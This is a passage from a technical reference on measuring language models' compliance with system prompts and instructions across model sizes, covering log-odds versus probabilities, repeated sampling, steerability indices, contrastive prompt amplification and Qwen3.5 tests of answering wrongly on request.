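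The reference text may also be something that the model would never write. A post-trained assistant might answer in French with a friendly opening and a bulleted list, and so give a low probability to the one plain sentence that a researcher chose as the reference. Teacher forcing can also understate the effect of a system prompt, because once the model has been given the first few French words, the rest of the French sentence is likely whatever the system prompt asks for. Suppose that a system prompt raises the probability of the first French token from 1% to 50% and leaves the probabilities of the other 19 tokens unchanged. The model now starts in French half the time instead of almost never, but its per-token probability has risen by only about a fifth.

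Reference texts can still be useful. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used the average log-likelihood of reference solutions to school mathematics problems to predict how often language models would solve the problems. The relationship was stable enough for long-range forecasts. But the method may transfer poorly to system prompts, because an instruction like "answer in French" constrains a correct answer much less than a worked solution does.

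When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning. *LUMOS* scores the answer together with reasoning that the model has generated. If that reasoning already includes a decision to answer in French, a French answer is almost certain. The score then mostly reflects which piece of reasoning the researchers happened to sample, so they would need to average over many samples.

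Post-training can also change how concentrated the probabilities are. Dong and colleagues describe it as pulling models toward a single educated, accommodating assistant style. Suppose that post-training triples the log-odds between two candidate tokens, as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/3 would. In the example with six models, the third and fourth would move from −0.5 and 0.5 to −1.5 and 1.5, and the gap between their probabilities of complying would grow from 24 percentage points to 64. Their top choices would stay the same. Compliance can therefore appear to rise more abruptly with model size in a series where only the larger models have had heavy post-training than in one with uniform training.

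The log-probability of the compliant response can improve while behaviour stays the same or gets worse. For example, as models grow, the probability of the compliant response might rise from 1% to 3% while that of the default response rises from 10% to 60%, because larger models assign less probability to nonsense. The log-probability of the compliant response would then rise, but its log-odds against the default response would fall from −2.3 to −3.0.

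Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that comparing the right answer with the other choices makes forecasting harder. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, with no system prompts, and measured how closely each question's score tracked training compute. On a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other choices. The Brier score was no better, and accuracy was worse. The probabilities of the wrong answers fluctuate as models grow, which makes every score that compares answers fluctuate too.

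The log-probability of a compliant response is likely to rise smoothly with model size, but it is a poor predictor of what the model will do. Log-odds predict behaviour much better but are harder to extrapolate, because they also depend on how the probability of the default response changes. Reporting the probabilities of the two responses separately would let readers see which one caused a change in the log-odds.

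### Sampling until the model complies

Repeated sampling avoids most of these problems because it counts every compliant reply, whatever its wording, length or tokens. Hu and colleagues used one such method, PassUntil, to detect very low success rates, and it could also measure compliance with a system prompt. Each reply would still pass or fail, so any cut-off in the checking program would remain. The method also measures behaviour under sampling, so it can't show how a model would behave under greedy decoding.

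Hu and colleagues estimated the compliance rate as $r$ successes divided by $K$ attempts, sometimes stopping after only one success. With $r = 1$, lucky early successes inflate the average estimate. If a model complies 1% of the time, the expected value of $1/K$ is about 4.7%. Waiting for at least two successes and using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ removes the bias.

Their main interest was the shape of the curve. The power law for loss from the third section implies a success rate of the form $P(N) \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$. Taking logarithms twice should therefore turn the curve into a straight line:

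$$\log(-\log P) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

They fitted this rule to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. They got this close by fitting a separate curve to each problem, whereas a single curve for all the problems predicted 6.55%. For problems that the small models never solved, they combined the two approaches by estimating success from the probability of a reference solution. The separate curves did worse on naming films from emoji, where they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%.

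The straight line did not hold everywhere. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, which the models had to learn from four examples. On five of them, success grew increasingly faster than the line predicted, which they call "accelerated emergence". On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the researchers couldn't determine the shape of the curve.

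They showed mathematically that a chain of reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the rule, easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step later holds the model back, so growth slows. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves quickly with size eventually overtakes the others. A curve with two mechanisms fit better, but it has more adjustable constants, each task had only 20 questions, and they describe their own test of the idea as superficial.

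These tasks used examples, not system prompts, but like system prompts, they require the model to follow its input against its habits. If compliance accelerates in the same way, forecasts based on small models will be too low, even though the curve has no jump.

### Movement from a model's own baseline

Miehling and colleagues' steerability index, which the first section gave for the positive direction, measures movement from a model's own baseline. A corresponding index covers the negative direction. When the model's behaviour lies between the two extremes, the distances in the formula reduce to differences between averages, so the index is the change in the average answer as a share of the whole scale.

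They tested six models on 32 traits and views, using 25 questions in each direction and repeating the experiment five times. Models usually moved further in the negative direction. With one statement in the system prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 moved an average of 0.22 of the scale toward the positive extreme and 0.56 toward the negative. Some of this asymmetry may come from the baselines. Phi-3-mini, for example, was already so close to one extreme on openness that it had almost no room to move further.

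The index doesn't adjust for that lack of room. It is 0.09 when a system prompt raises the share of conscientious answers from 90% to 99%, and 0.10 when the share rises from 50% to 60%. Yet the first change is nine-tenths of the possible increase, and it raises the log-odds by 2.4, compared with 0.4 for the second. A low index can therefore mean either that a model barely responded to the system prompt or that its answers had little room to change.

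There is also a cut-off inside the index, since the benchmark records each answer as yes or no. Dong and colleagues ran it at a temperature of zero, so a system prompt that moved "yes" from 10% to 45% would have had no effect on the recorded answer. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, avoid this by applying the same kind of subtraction to the model's probabilities. Their targeted persuasion score is

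$$\rho = W\big(P(\cdot \mid q), \sigma\big) - W\big(P(\cdot \mid t,q), \sigma\big)$$

where $W$ is again a distance between distributions, $q$ is a question, $t$ is a text placed before it and $\sigma$ is the target distribution of answers. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the probability of the target answer. An earlier measure, in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), records how much a text changes the distribution of answers but not whether the change is in the intended direction.

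Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary context instead of system prompts. In one test, they gave a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters false statements about countries' official languages. Some statements made the false answer much more probable without making it the top choice. In another test, models of four sizes rated films after reading nine positive reviews and one negative one. The negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, especially on the model with 0.5 billion parameters. This pattern did not appear in the ratings the models gave. So even a very small model can respond to its input in ways that don't show in its top choice.

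For some instructions, researchers can measure how far a reply misses the target. A program that counts words can record how far a reply falls short of 400 words, so that 399 words no longer scores the same as ten. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) did this for requests in the user's message to rewrite a passage, for instance to make it longer or more formal. It measured four attributes of the result and separated errors along the requested direction from unrequested changes. The typical error along the requested direction was 0.67 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.46 for the version with 70 billion. Total error barely improved, and unrequested changes remained common. For example, models asked to make a text harder to read also made it more formal. Measuring only the requested attribute would have overstated the benefit of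 size.

### Turning up the system prompt

If a model's log-odds move in the right direction but stay below zero, amplifying the movement should make the model comply. Dong and colleagues tested a method that does this. At each token, they compute the model's scores under the target system prompt, $z^{\text{sys}}$, and under a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant", $z^{\text{def}}$. They then choose the next token from

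$$\text{softmax}\left(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. For the choice between a compliant and a default token, the log-odds become

$$\Lambda_\alpha = \Lambda_{\text{def}} + (1+\alpha)(\Lambda_{\text{sys}} - \Lambda_{\text{def}})$$

Suppose the log-odds are −5 under the default prompt and −2 under the target prompt. The model fails to comply. Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the shift from 3 to 6, which raises the log-odds to 1, and the model complies. If the target prompt had no effect on the log-odds, no value of $\alpha$ would make the model comply.

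They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks. One task was a version of IFEval with the constraints moved into the system prompt. Another was the student imitation task from the first section, with a strong student as well as a weak one. For the weak student, lower accuracy means better compliance.

| Model | IFEval constraints met, $\alpha$ = 0 → 1 | Accuracy as weak student, $\alpha$ = 0 → 1 | Accuracy as strong student, $\alpha$ = 0 → 1 |
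|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8% → 65.0% | 88.0% → 46.5% | 91.0% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9% → 68.0% | 91.0% → 31.5% | 92.5% → 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.3% → 70.4% | 94.5% → 44.5% | 95.0% → 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% → 80.3% | 43.0% → 12.5% | 83.5% → 75.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9% → 81.5% | 19.0% → 13.0% | 89.0% → 88.0% |

The student task gives the clearest evidence of a hidden signal. Under ordinary decoding, the Qwen models seemed to ignore the instruction to be weak at mathematics. Amplification cut their accuracy under that instruction by about half or more, yet they still solved about as many problems as before when told to be strong. If amplification had only damaged the models, accuracy would have fallen under both instructions. Some damage did appear at $\alpha = 2$, where the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy as a strong student dropped to 75.5%.

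On Miehling and colleagues' benchmark, amplification raised the steerability of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.60 to 0.71, slightly above the 14-billion-parameter model's score without amplification. Every model also improved on a fourth task, writing at the level of a given age.

In the remaining task, the system prompt restricted Llama 3.1 to one subject, such as medicine. Amplification with $\alpha = 1$ raised the share of ordinary off-topic questions that the model refused from 18% to 61%, but lowered the share of legitimate questions that it accepted from 99% to 73%. Using a prompt that described an overly helpful assistant as the contrast, instead of the default prompt, worked better. With $\alpha = 3$, the model then refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones.

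All five models were well above the sizes at which the French example changed most. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) applied a similar contrast to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, choosing only among the ten tokens that the model already ranked as most likely. The system prompts described the kind of answer a particular user would want, and GPT-4o mini graded compliance from 1 to 5. The contrast alone raised the average score from 3.25 to 3.68. Adding a component trained on 65,000 examples raised it to 3.95, but that further gain could come from new information learned in training rather than from a signal already in the model.

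These results and the effect of extra attention to the system prompt in the French example suggest that smaller models often register a system prompt without fully following it. This is evidence against the ability being absent in them. Finding out how the signal grows with size would require measuring the unamplified shift in log-odds across a model family.

A weak signal doesn't explain every failure, either. Dong and colleagues rewrote the IFEval system prompts in five styles for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without amplification, the model met between 57% and 64% of the constraints, depending on the style. With $\alpha = 1$, it met between 65% and 69%. Amplification made up for weak wording but left about a third of the constraints unmet, and in the style tested at $\alpha = 2$, the model did worse than with no amplification. Some of those failures may come from a lack of skill.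 A model that can't keep track of how many words it has written will miss a word limit however strongly the system prompt influences it.

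## What happens to compliance as one model family grows?

In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina separated failures of skill from failures of compliance by asking models questions they could already answer and telling them to answer differently. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They put the instructions in the user's message, and the paper mentions no system prompt.

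### Wrong answers on request

The study used three tasks with three datasets each. In multiple-choice tests, the model had to choose an incorrect option. In sentiment tests, it had to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, such as "negative" for a positive film review. In arithmetic problems, it had to give double the correct answer.

The researchers wrote each instruction in three ways. One told the model to answer incorrectly, while a longer version told it to work out the right option and then select a different one. They turned off the models' reasoning mode. For multiple choice and sentiment, they counted the permitted answer with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. For arithmetic, they generated a reply with greedy decoding and extracted the final number.

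Each model answered every question under a normal instruction and under the conflicting one. If $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat y^{\text{s}}$ the model's answer under the normal (standard) instruction and $\hat y^{\text{ns}}$ its answer under the conflicting (non-standard) one, the failure rate is

$$f = P(\hat y^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat y^{\text{s}} = y)$$

If a model answers 100 questions correctly when asked normally, and still answers 80 of them correctly when told to get them wrong, its failure rate is 80%.

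Excluding questions the model can't answer matters most for weak models. When told to choose a wrong option on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the 0.8B model did so 53% of the time, but it also got 43% of the questions wrong when asked normally. Among the questions it could answer, it complied only 29% of the time.

These are the failure rates, averaged over the three wordings:

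| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6% | 83.6% | 30.8% | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| Multi-class Sentiment (informal texts) | 95.7% | 89.8% | 29.5% | 20.0% | 2.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6% | 84.1% | 36.8% | 49.9% | 8.6% |
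| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7% | 94.1% | 32.5% | 57.3% | 2.4% |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.8% | 24.2% | 25.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 5.2% | 17.7% |

The largest model failed far less often than the smallest on every dataset. On the sentiment datasets, the smallest model's failures had little to do with its ability to classify sentiment, since it labeled 82% to 93% of the texts correctly when asked normally. When told to give the opposite label, it gave the true label about one percentage point more often than it had without that instruction.

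The fall came at different sizes on different datasets, so there was no single size at which Qwen3.5 models began to follow conflicting instructions. The biggest drop was between 4B and 9B on RACE-Middle, between 2B and 4B on the other multiple-choice sets and all three sentiment sets, and between 0.8B and 2B on the arithmetic sets. Even RACE-Middle and ARC-Challenge differed, although both asked the model to choose a wrong option. This is possibly because RACE-Middle prompts have a reading passage between the instruction and the question, which may weaken the instruction's influence, but the researchers didn't test this.

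The early fall on arithmetic probably overstates compliance. A model told to double an answer of 12 passes if it replies with anything other than 12, including wrong answers such as 23 or 7. The paper doesn't report how many replies were correctly doubled. The numbers are also small. When asked normally, the 0.8B model solved only about 16 of the 180 MultiArith problems, and the 2B model solved about 11.

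### Larger models that failed more often

On all three multiple-choice sets, the 2B model failed more often than the 0.8B model. Lucky guesses may account for some of this difference. If a model picks at random among four options whenever it can't work out the answer, about 18% of the 0.8B model's correct answers on ARC-Challenge would be lucky guesses. If it guessed again on those questions under the conflicting instruction, three-quarters of the lucky answers would become wrong and count as compliance. Its failure rate would then be about 87% even if the instruction had no effect. The same calculation gives 94% for the 2B model, which can answer more of the questions without guessing.

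The actual rates were 80% and 92%, so luck could explain more than half of that reversal. Luck doesn't explain the reversal on RACE-Middle, where the 0.8B model changed fewer answers than fresh guessing would produce. But the difference there was only about two points, and results varied enough across the three wordings that none of the three reversals is reliable.

On MultiArith, the 27B model failed more often than the 9B model. It repeated the original answer on about 31 of the 175 problems it could solve, compared with about 7 of 141 for the 9B model. Farajidizaji and Raina suggest that the largest model sometimes reverts to ordinary arithmetic. The scoring may also have overstated the 9B model's compliance, since any error it made while trying to double an answer counted as compliance.

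### The same results in log-odds

The failure rate depends on the model's top choice, so it has a cut-off. To see how much the cut-off affects the curve, we can convert each rate into log-odds of compliance across the whole dataset:

$$\log\frac{1-f}{f}$$

The conversion is this reference's own and does not appear in the paper. It gives these values for four of the nine datasets:

| Log-odds of compliance | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
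|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | −3.1 | −3.9 | −1.4 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.4 | −2.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | −3.1 | −2.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| MAWPS | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

On RACE-Middle, compliance rises from 19% to 75% between 4B and 9B, but in log-odds this is an increase of 2.5, only slightly more than the 2.4 between 2B and 4B. After a flat start, the log-odds climb fairly steadily, with successive increases of 2.4, 2.2 and 1.3 per doubling in size. The rise from 4B to 9B looks sudden mostly because it crosses the middle of the percentage scale, where a given change in log-odds changes the percentage most.

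The flat start is harder to explain away. If the log-odds had risen at their later average rate from the beginning, the 0.8B model would have complied about 0.2% of the time instead of 4.3%. The bend could mean that models don't respond to this instruction until they reach some size between 2B and 4B, and respond more as they grow beyond it.

But the scoring could also create the bend. Some answers change when the prompt changes, regardless of what the new prompt asks for. If 2% to 4% of RACE-Middle answers did this, measured compliance couldn't fall below that level, and the log-odds would level off between −3.9 and −3.2, however much probability the small models gave the right answer.

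The other datasets neither prove nor exclude a threshold between 2B and 4B. On all six multiple-choice and sentiment sets, the log-odds rose by 2.2 to 3.5 between those sizes, faster per doubling than between any other neighbouring sizes. On the arithmetic sets, they barely moved there. The consistency across six datasets is suggestive, but all six rely on the same two models, so an unusually good 4B model or an unusually poor 2B model would produce the same pattern. No intermediate model is available to test, since Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) lists eight models in the family and none has between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

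Log-odds for individual questions would help more than log-odds calculated from overall rates. For question $i$, the relevant quantity is

$$\Lambda_i = \log P(\text{most probable wrong option}) - \log P(\text{right option})$$

The model complies when $\Lambda_i$ is above zero. Suppose that across a dataset these values follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The compliance rate is then

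$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/\sigma}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

The log-odds of the overall rate thus depend on both how close the average question is to compliance and how much questions differ. For example, the 0.8B model's −3.1 could come from a mean of −6.2 and a spread of 2, and the 2B model's −3.9 from a mean of −3.9 and a spread of 1. In that case, the average preference would have moved substantially toward compliance while the compliance rate fell.

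For multiple choice and sentiment, the researchers already used the first-token scores needed to calculate $\Lambda_i$, but they reported only the top choices. Comparing $\Lambda_i$ under the normal and conflicting instructions would show how far the instruction moved each model. A shift that was near zero at 0.8B and 2B but large at 4B would be good evidence of a threshold, while steady growth from 0.8B upward would mean the flat start was a measurement artifact.

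### Abrupt wordings and a gradual average

Averaging over wordings can also hide how compliance changes with model size. On most of the multiple-choice and sentiment sets, the three wordings gave similar results at 0.8B and 27B but very different ones at 4B or 9B. Farajidizaji and Raina describe models as most sensitive to wording between 4B and 9B. On the arithmetic sets, where failures fell at smaller sizes, results differed most between wordings at 0.8B.

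The 9B model's results on FinancialPhraseBank varied the most, with the standard deviation of 47 points mentioned earlier. Its failure rate averaged 57% across three wordings. That average and spread are possible only if the model disobeyed one wording about 2% to 6% of the time and each of the other two about 66% to 100% of the time.

We would expect this if different wordings crossed the cut-off at different sizes. Suppose a model family switches from complete failure to complete compliance at 3 billion parameters for one wording, 6 billion for another and 12 billion for the third. The average failure rate would be 100% at 2B, 67% at 4B, 33% at 9B and zero at 27B. The average would fall gradually even though each wording had an abrupt threshold, and results would differ between wordings only at the middle sizes. A smooth average over wordings is therefore weak evidence that compliance with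 any one instruction rises smoothly.

This simple picture also implies that once a model family follows a wording, its larger models keep following it. FinancialPhraseBank is an exception. The 4B model's failure rate averaged 33% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 27 points, so it can't have been above about 64% with any of them. The 9B model therefore did worse than the 4B model with two of the three.

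For the sentiment and arithmetic tests, the researchers ran the smaller models themselves but used a commercial service for 9B and 27B, and they did not control its numerical precision. Differences between the smaller and larger models may therefore not be due to size alone. The switch to the service is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because failures on Multi-class Sentiment fell between 4B and 9B despite it. Publishing the failure rate for each wording would show which instructions became less effective.

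### Gains in other model families

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested related instructions on several model families. It took questions with fixed answer options and asked models to modify the answer, for instance by writing it in capitals, reversing its letters or adding one to it if it was a number. The instruction was in the prompt with the question, not in a system prompt. Models reasoned before answering, and only an exact match with the modified answer earned credit. The researchers compared these scores with the models' scores when they only had to give the letter of the right option.

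The older Qwen2.5 family had six sizes in the test. The second and third rows of scores follow from the published baselines and drops:

| Qwen2.5 parameters (billions) | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for giving the letter | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Average score with modifications | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Score for adding one to numbers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
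| Average relative drop | 90.5% | 69.7% | 56.5% | 52.8% | 39.9% | 37.3% |

The relative drop shrank with each increase in model size, with no sign of an initial plateau. It also shrank with size in Meta's Llama models (from 87.6% at 1 billion parameters to 52.5% at 70 billion), Microsoft's Phi models (from 75.5% at 3.8 billion to 63.2% at 14 billion) and Google's Gemma 2 (from 56.5% at 9 billion to 45.3% at 27 billion).

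The scores were pass-or-fail, but averaging over easy and hard instructions smoothed the curve. On the instruction to add one to numbers, the score jumped from 0.02 at 3 billion parameters to 0.44 at 7 billion, which the average hides. Llama's scores on the same instruction rose more evenly, from 0.02 at 1 billion parameters to 0.10 at 3 billion, 0.28 at 8 billion and 0.40 at 70 billion.

The trend also depends on how one measures the drop. In absolute terms, the instructions lowered the Qwen2.5 models' scores by 0.30 to 0.39 at every size, with no improvement as the models grew. The relative drop is a fairer measure, because a model that scores 0.36 without modifications can't fall by 0.39. But it is less meaningful when the unmodified score is very low, as with the smallest Llama, which scored only 0.10.

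Unlike the Qwen3.5 failure rate, this score mixes compliance with skill, because a model may try to reverse a word and get the letters wrong. Murthy and colleagues sorted many errors automatically by checking whether the output matched a known mistake, such as giving the right answer without the requested change. On tasks that involved changing text, the smallest Qwen2.5 model made more instruction-following errors than knowledge errors. For the smallest Llama, the checker couldn't classify the output in nearly 48% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign of more severe failure.

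In a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, every model failed when told to flip the labels in a classification task. The Qwen3.5 27B model, released two years later, flips sentiment labels more than 90% of the time on all three datasets.

### When bigger models followed instructions less well

Earlier researchers had found instructions that larger models followed less well than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) reported the results of a public contest for tasks on which performance falls as models grow. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The tasks were texts for the model to complete, with no system prompt, and most of the models had no post-training.

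Several winning tasks gave instructions that conflicted with what models usually write. Memo Trap asked for a famous quotation with a different last word, and larger models more often gave the original ending. Redefine told the model to treat π as 462 and then asked for the first digit of π. Resisting Correction asked the model to copy a sentence containing a mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct it. On that task, compliance fell more steeply with size in two series of models trained further on human preferences, although such training is meant to improve instruction following.

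McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining. If the default response then strengthens faster than the instruction's influence, compliance falls with size. The reversals between 0.8B and 2B could have the same cause, since the 2B model had learned the right answers better.

NeQA, another of the contest's tasks, closely resembles the Qwen3.5 tests. It consists of questions from OpenBookQA, one of the datasets Farajidizaji and Raina used, with the word "not" inserted. Small models guessed at random, while many larger ones did worse than random because they answered the original question. McKenzie and colleagues describe three stages, in which a model can do neither the original task nor the negated one, then only the original, and finally both. The 2B model fits the middle stage and the 27B model the last. The 0.8B model doesn't quite fit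 the first, because its failure rate on OpenBookQA was 71%, and random guessing would give 25%.

The recovery predicted by the last stage has precedents. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance recovered in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven prize tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, all the declining trends became U-shaped or flat. A forecast based only on the smaller models would have wrongly predicted further decline.

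Larger models in newer families still do worse on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such benchmark problems, 4% to 11% of the problems in each benchmark. Most of them test reasoning and knowledge rather than whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a habit. Some of the declines may also be due to chance, because the list includes only problems on which larger models did worse.

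### Do harder instructions require larger models?

The Qwen3.5 family follows ordinary instructions at smaller sizes than it follows instructions to answer wrongly. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, publishes their scores on IFEval, with its constraints on such things as length and format, and on IFBench, whose newer kinds of constraint make it harder to train for. Both tests put instructions in the user's message. The last row gives compliance on RACE-Middle for comparison:

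| | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 44.0% | 78.6% | 89.8% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| IFBench | 21.0% | 41.3% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 76.5% |
| RACE-Middle, wrong option chosen | 4.3% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 74.9% | 95.9% |

If we interpolate in log-odds, the scores pass 50% at roughly 0.9 billion parameters on IFEval, 3 billion on IFBench and 6 billion on RACE-Middle. The comparison is rough because the models reasoned before answering on IFEval and IFBench but not on RACE-Middle. Qwen also reports IFEval scores without reasoning for the two smallest models, 52.1% and 61.2%. The 2B model therefore meets most ordinary requests even without reasoning, yet almost never obeys an instruction to get a reading question wrong. Turning off reasoning shrinks the IFEval gap between these two models from 35 points to 9, so how steep the rise looks depends on whether the models reason first.

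These results suggest that the transition happens in larger models when instructions are harder. This claim is circular if "harder" just means that small models fail, so a better test would vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (October 2026) asked models to draft documents from an outline and attached constraints to individual sections, such as writing in German, using a word at least three times or covering a certain topic. They kept the topics and outlines the same while raising the number of constraints through four levels. All the instructions were in the user's message. Models received credit for each constraint they met, so a lower score isn't the result of all-or-nothing scoring.

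Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 on short documents with few constraints and 0.93 with the most, while OpenAI's much weaker GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47. They also found that adding constraints elsewhere in a document lowered scores on a section whose own constraints hadn't changed, by an average of 5.5% per level for GPT-5 nano and 1.5% for GPT-5.5.

The contrast looks different in log-odds, which are again this reference's own calculation:

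| Model and document length | Fewest constraints | Most constraints | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short | 0.97 | 0.93 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, short | 0.71 | 0.47 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.5, long | 0.98 | 0.91 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5 nano, long | 0.67 | 0.47 | −0.8 |

By this measure, the extra constraints hurt GPT-5.5 about as much as they hurt GPT-5 nano on short documents, and more on long ones. GPT-5.5's failures increased fourfold, from 2% to 9%, but the change looks minor because the model started so close to a perfect score. The figures are imprecise, because small errors matter a lot near the top of the scale and a language model judged compliance with some of the constraints. In a check against human ratings, that judge accepted 45 of 78 responses that people had rejected. Still, GPT-5 nano's collapse could be due to its lower starting score and not to any special fragility.

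If extra difficulty lowers the log-odds by the same amount $\delta$ at every size, and each doubling in size raises them by $b$, then the transition moves to a model larger by a factor of

$$2^{\delta/b}$$

The extra constraints on short documents have an effect of about $\delta = 1$, and the average slope on RACE-Middle above 2B is about $b = 2$. With these values, the model needs to be 1.4 times as large. If each doubling adds only 0.5, it needs to be four times as large. $b$ can't be estimated from the *LIFT* results because OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano, and the two models come from different generations.

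Which type of task is harder may depend on the model. Goldstein and colleagues also wrote tasks with no outline, in which each constraint applied to the whole response. GPT-5.5's average fell from 0.96 on the outlined documents to 0.71 on these tasks, while GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so the two models tied.

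## Is the cause model size or training?

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano probably differ in much more than size, as do most models that researchers compare. A larger model often comes from a different developer or year, with different training data and post-training. If compliance improves above a certain model size, the cause could be size or anything that changed along with it. Larger models don't always do better, since Phi-3 avoided stereotypes better than Llama-2 models up to 18 times its size.

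The evidence on this question comes from ordinary prompts, mostly those in IFEval, which puts its instructions in the user's message. None of it isolates the effect of system prompts.

### A false threshold at 68 billion parameters

The Open LLM Leaderboard is one of the largest public sources of IFEval scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its second version tested open models on six benchmarks and stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its creators considered those benchmarks outdated. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists some of the scores next to each model's size, training data and release date. Here are ten of the models, with two other benchmarks for comparison. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

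| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Released in 2024 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | July | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 8 | June | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 13 | June | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 34 | 3.6 | May | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 67 | 2 | January | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
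| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 15 | April | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 15 | July | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2 72B | 72 | 7 | June | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | 18 | September | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 110 | 3 | April | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Llama 3.1 scores 0.79 on IFEval with 8 billion parameters, while the Yi and DeepSeek models score near 0.6 with up to 67 billion. The two Llama 70B models score above 0.8. Testing only those two alongside Yi and DeepSeek would seem to show a sharp threshold at about 68 billion parameters, but this threshold only separates models with different training.

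A little algebra shows how far this can distort a trend. Suppose that a model's score depends on its size $N$ and on some measure $R$ of its training recipe:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta \log N + \gamma R + \text{noise}$$

If $R$ tends to change with $\log N$ at a rate $\delta$, a plot of score against size alone has the slope

$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

When larger models also have better training recipes, $\delta$ is positive and the plot exaggerates the effect of size, whereas worse recipes hide that effect.

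The ten models show how differences in training can hide an effect of size. In a fit to size alone, the IFEval score falls by about one point with each doubling of parameters. If the fit also includes the logarithm of training tokens, the score rises by about one point with each doubling of parameters and about ten with each doubling of tokens. With only ten models, neither size effect is distinguishable from zero. The token effect is large, but it partly reflects the other differences between training recipes, and the fit depends heavily on the three models trained on fewer than 4 trillion tokens.

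Comparisons between models of the same size are easier to interpret because size cannot explain a difference in their scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored six points higher than Llama 3 70B, which came out three months earlier and had about the same amount of training data. Qwen2.5 72B also scored six points higher than Qwen2 72B, but it was trained on more than twice as much data.

### Curves through thousands of models

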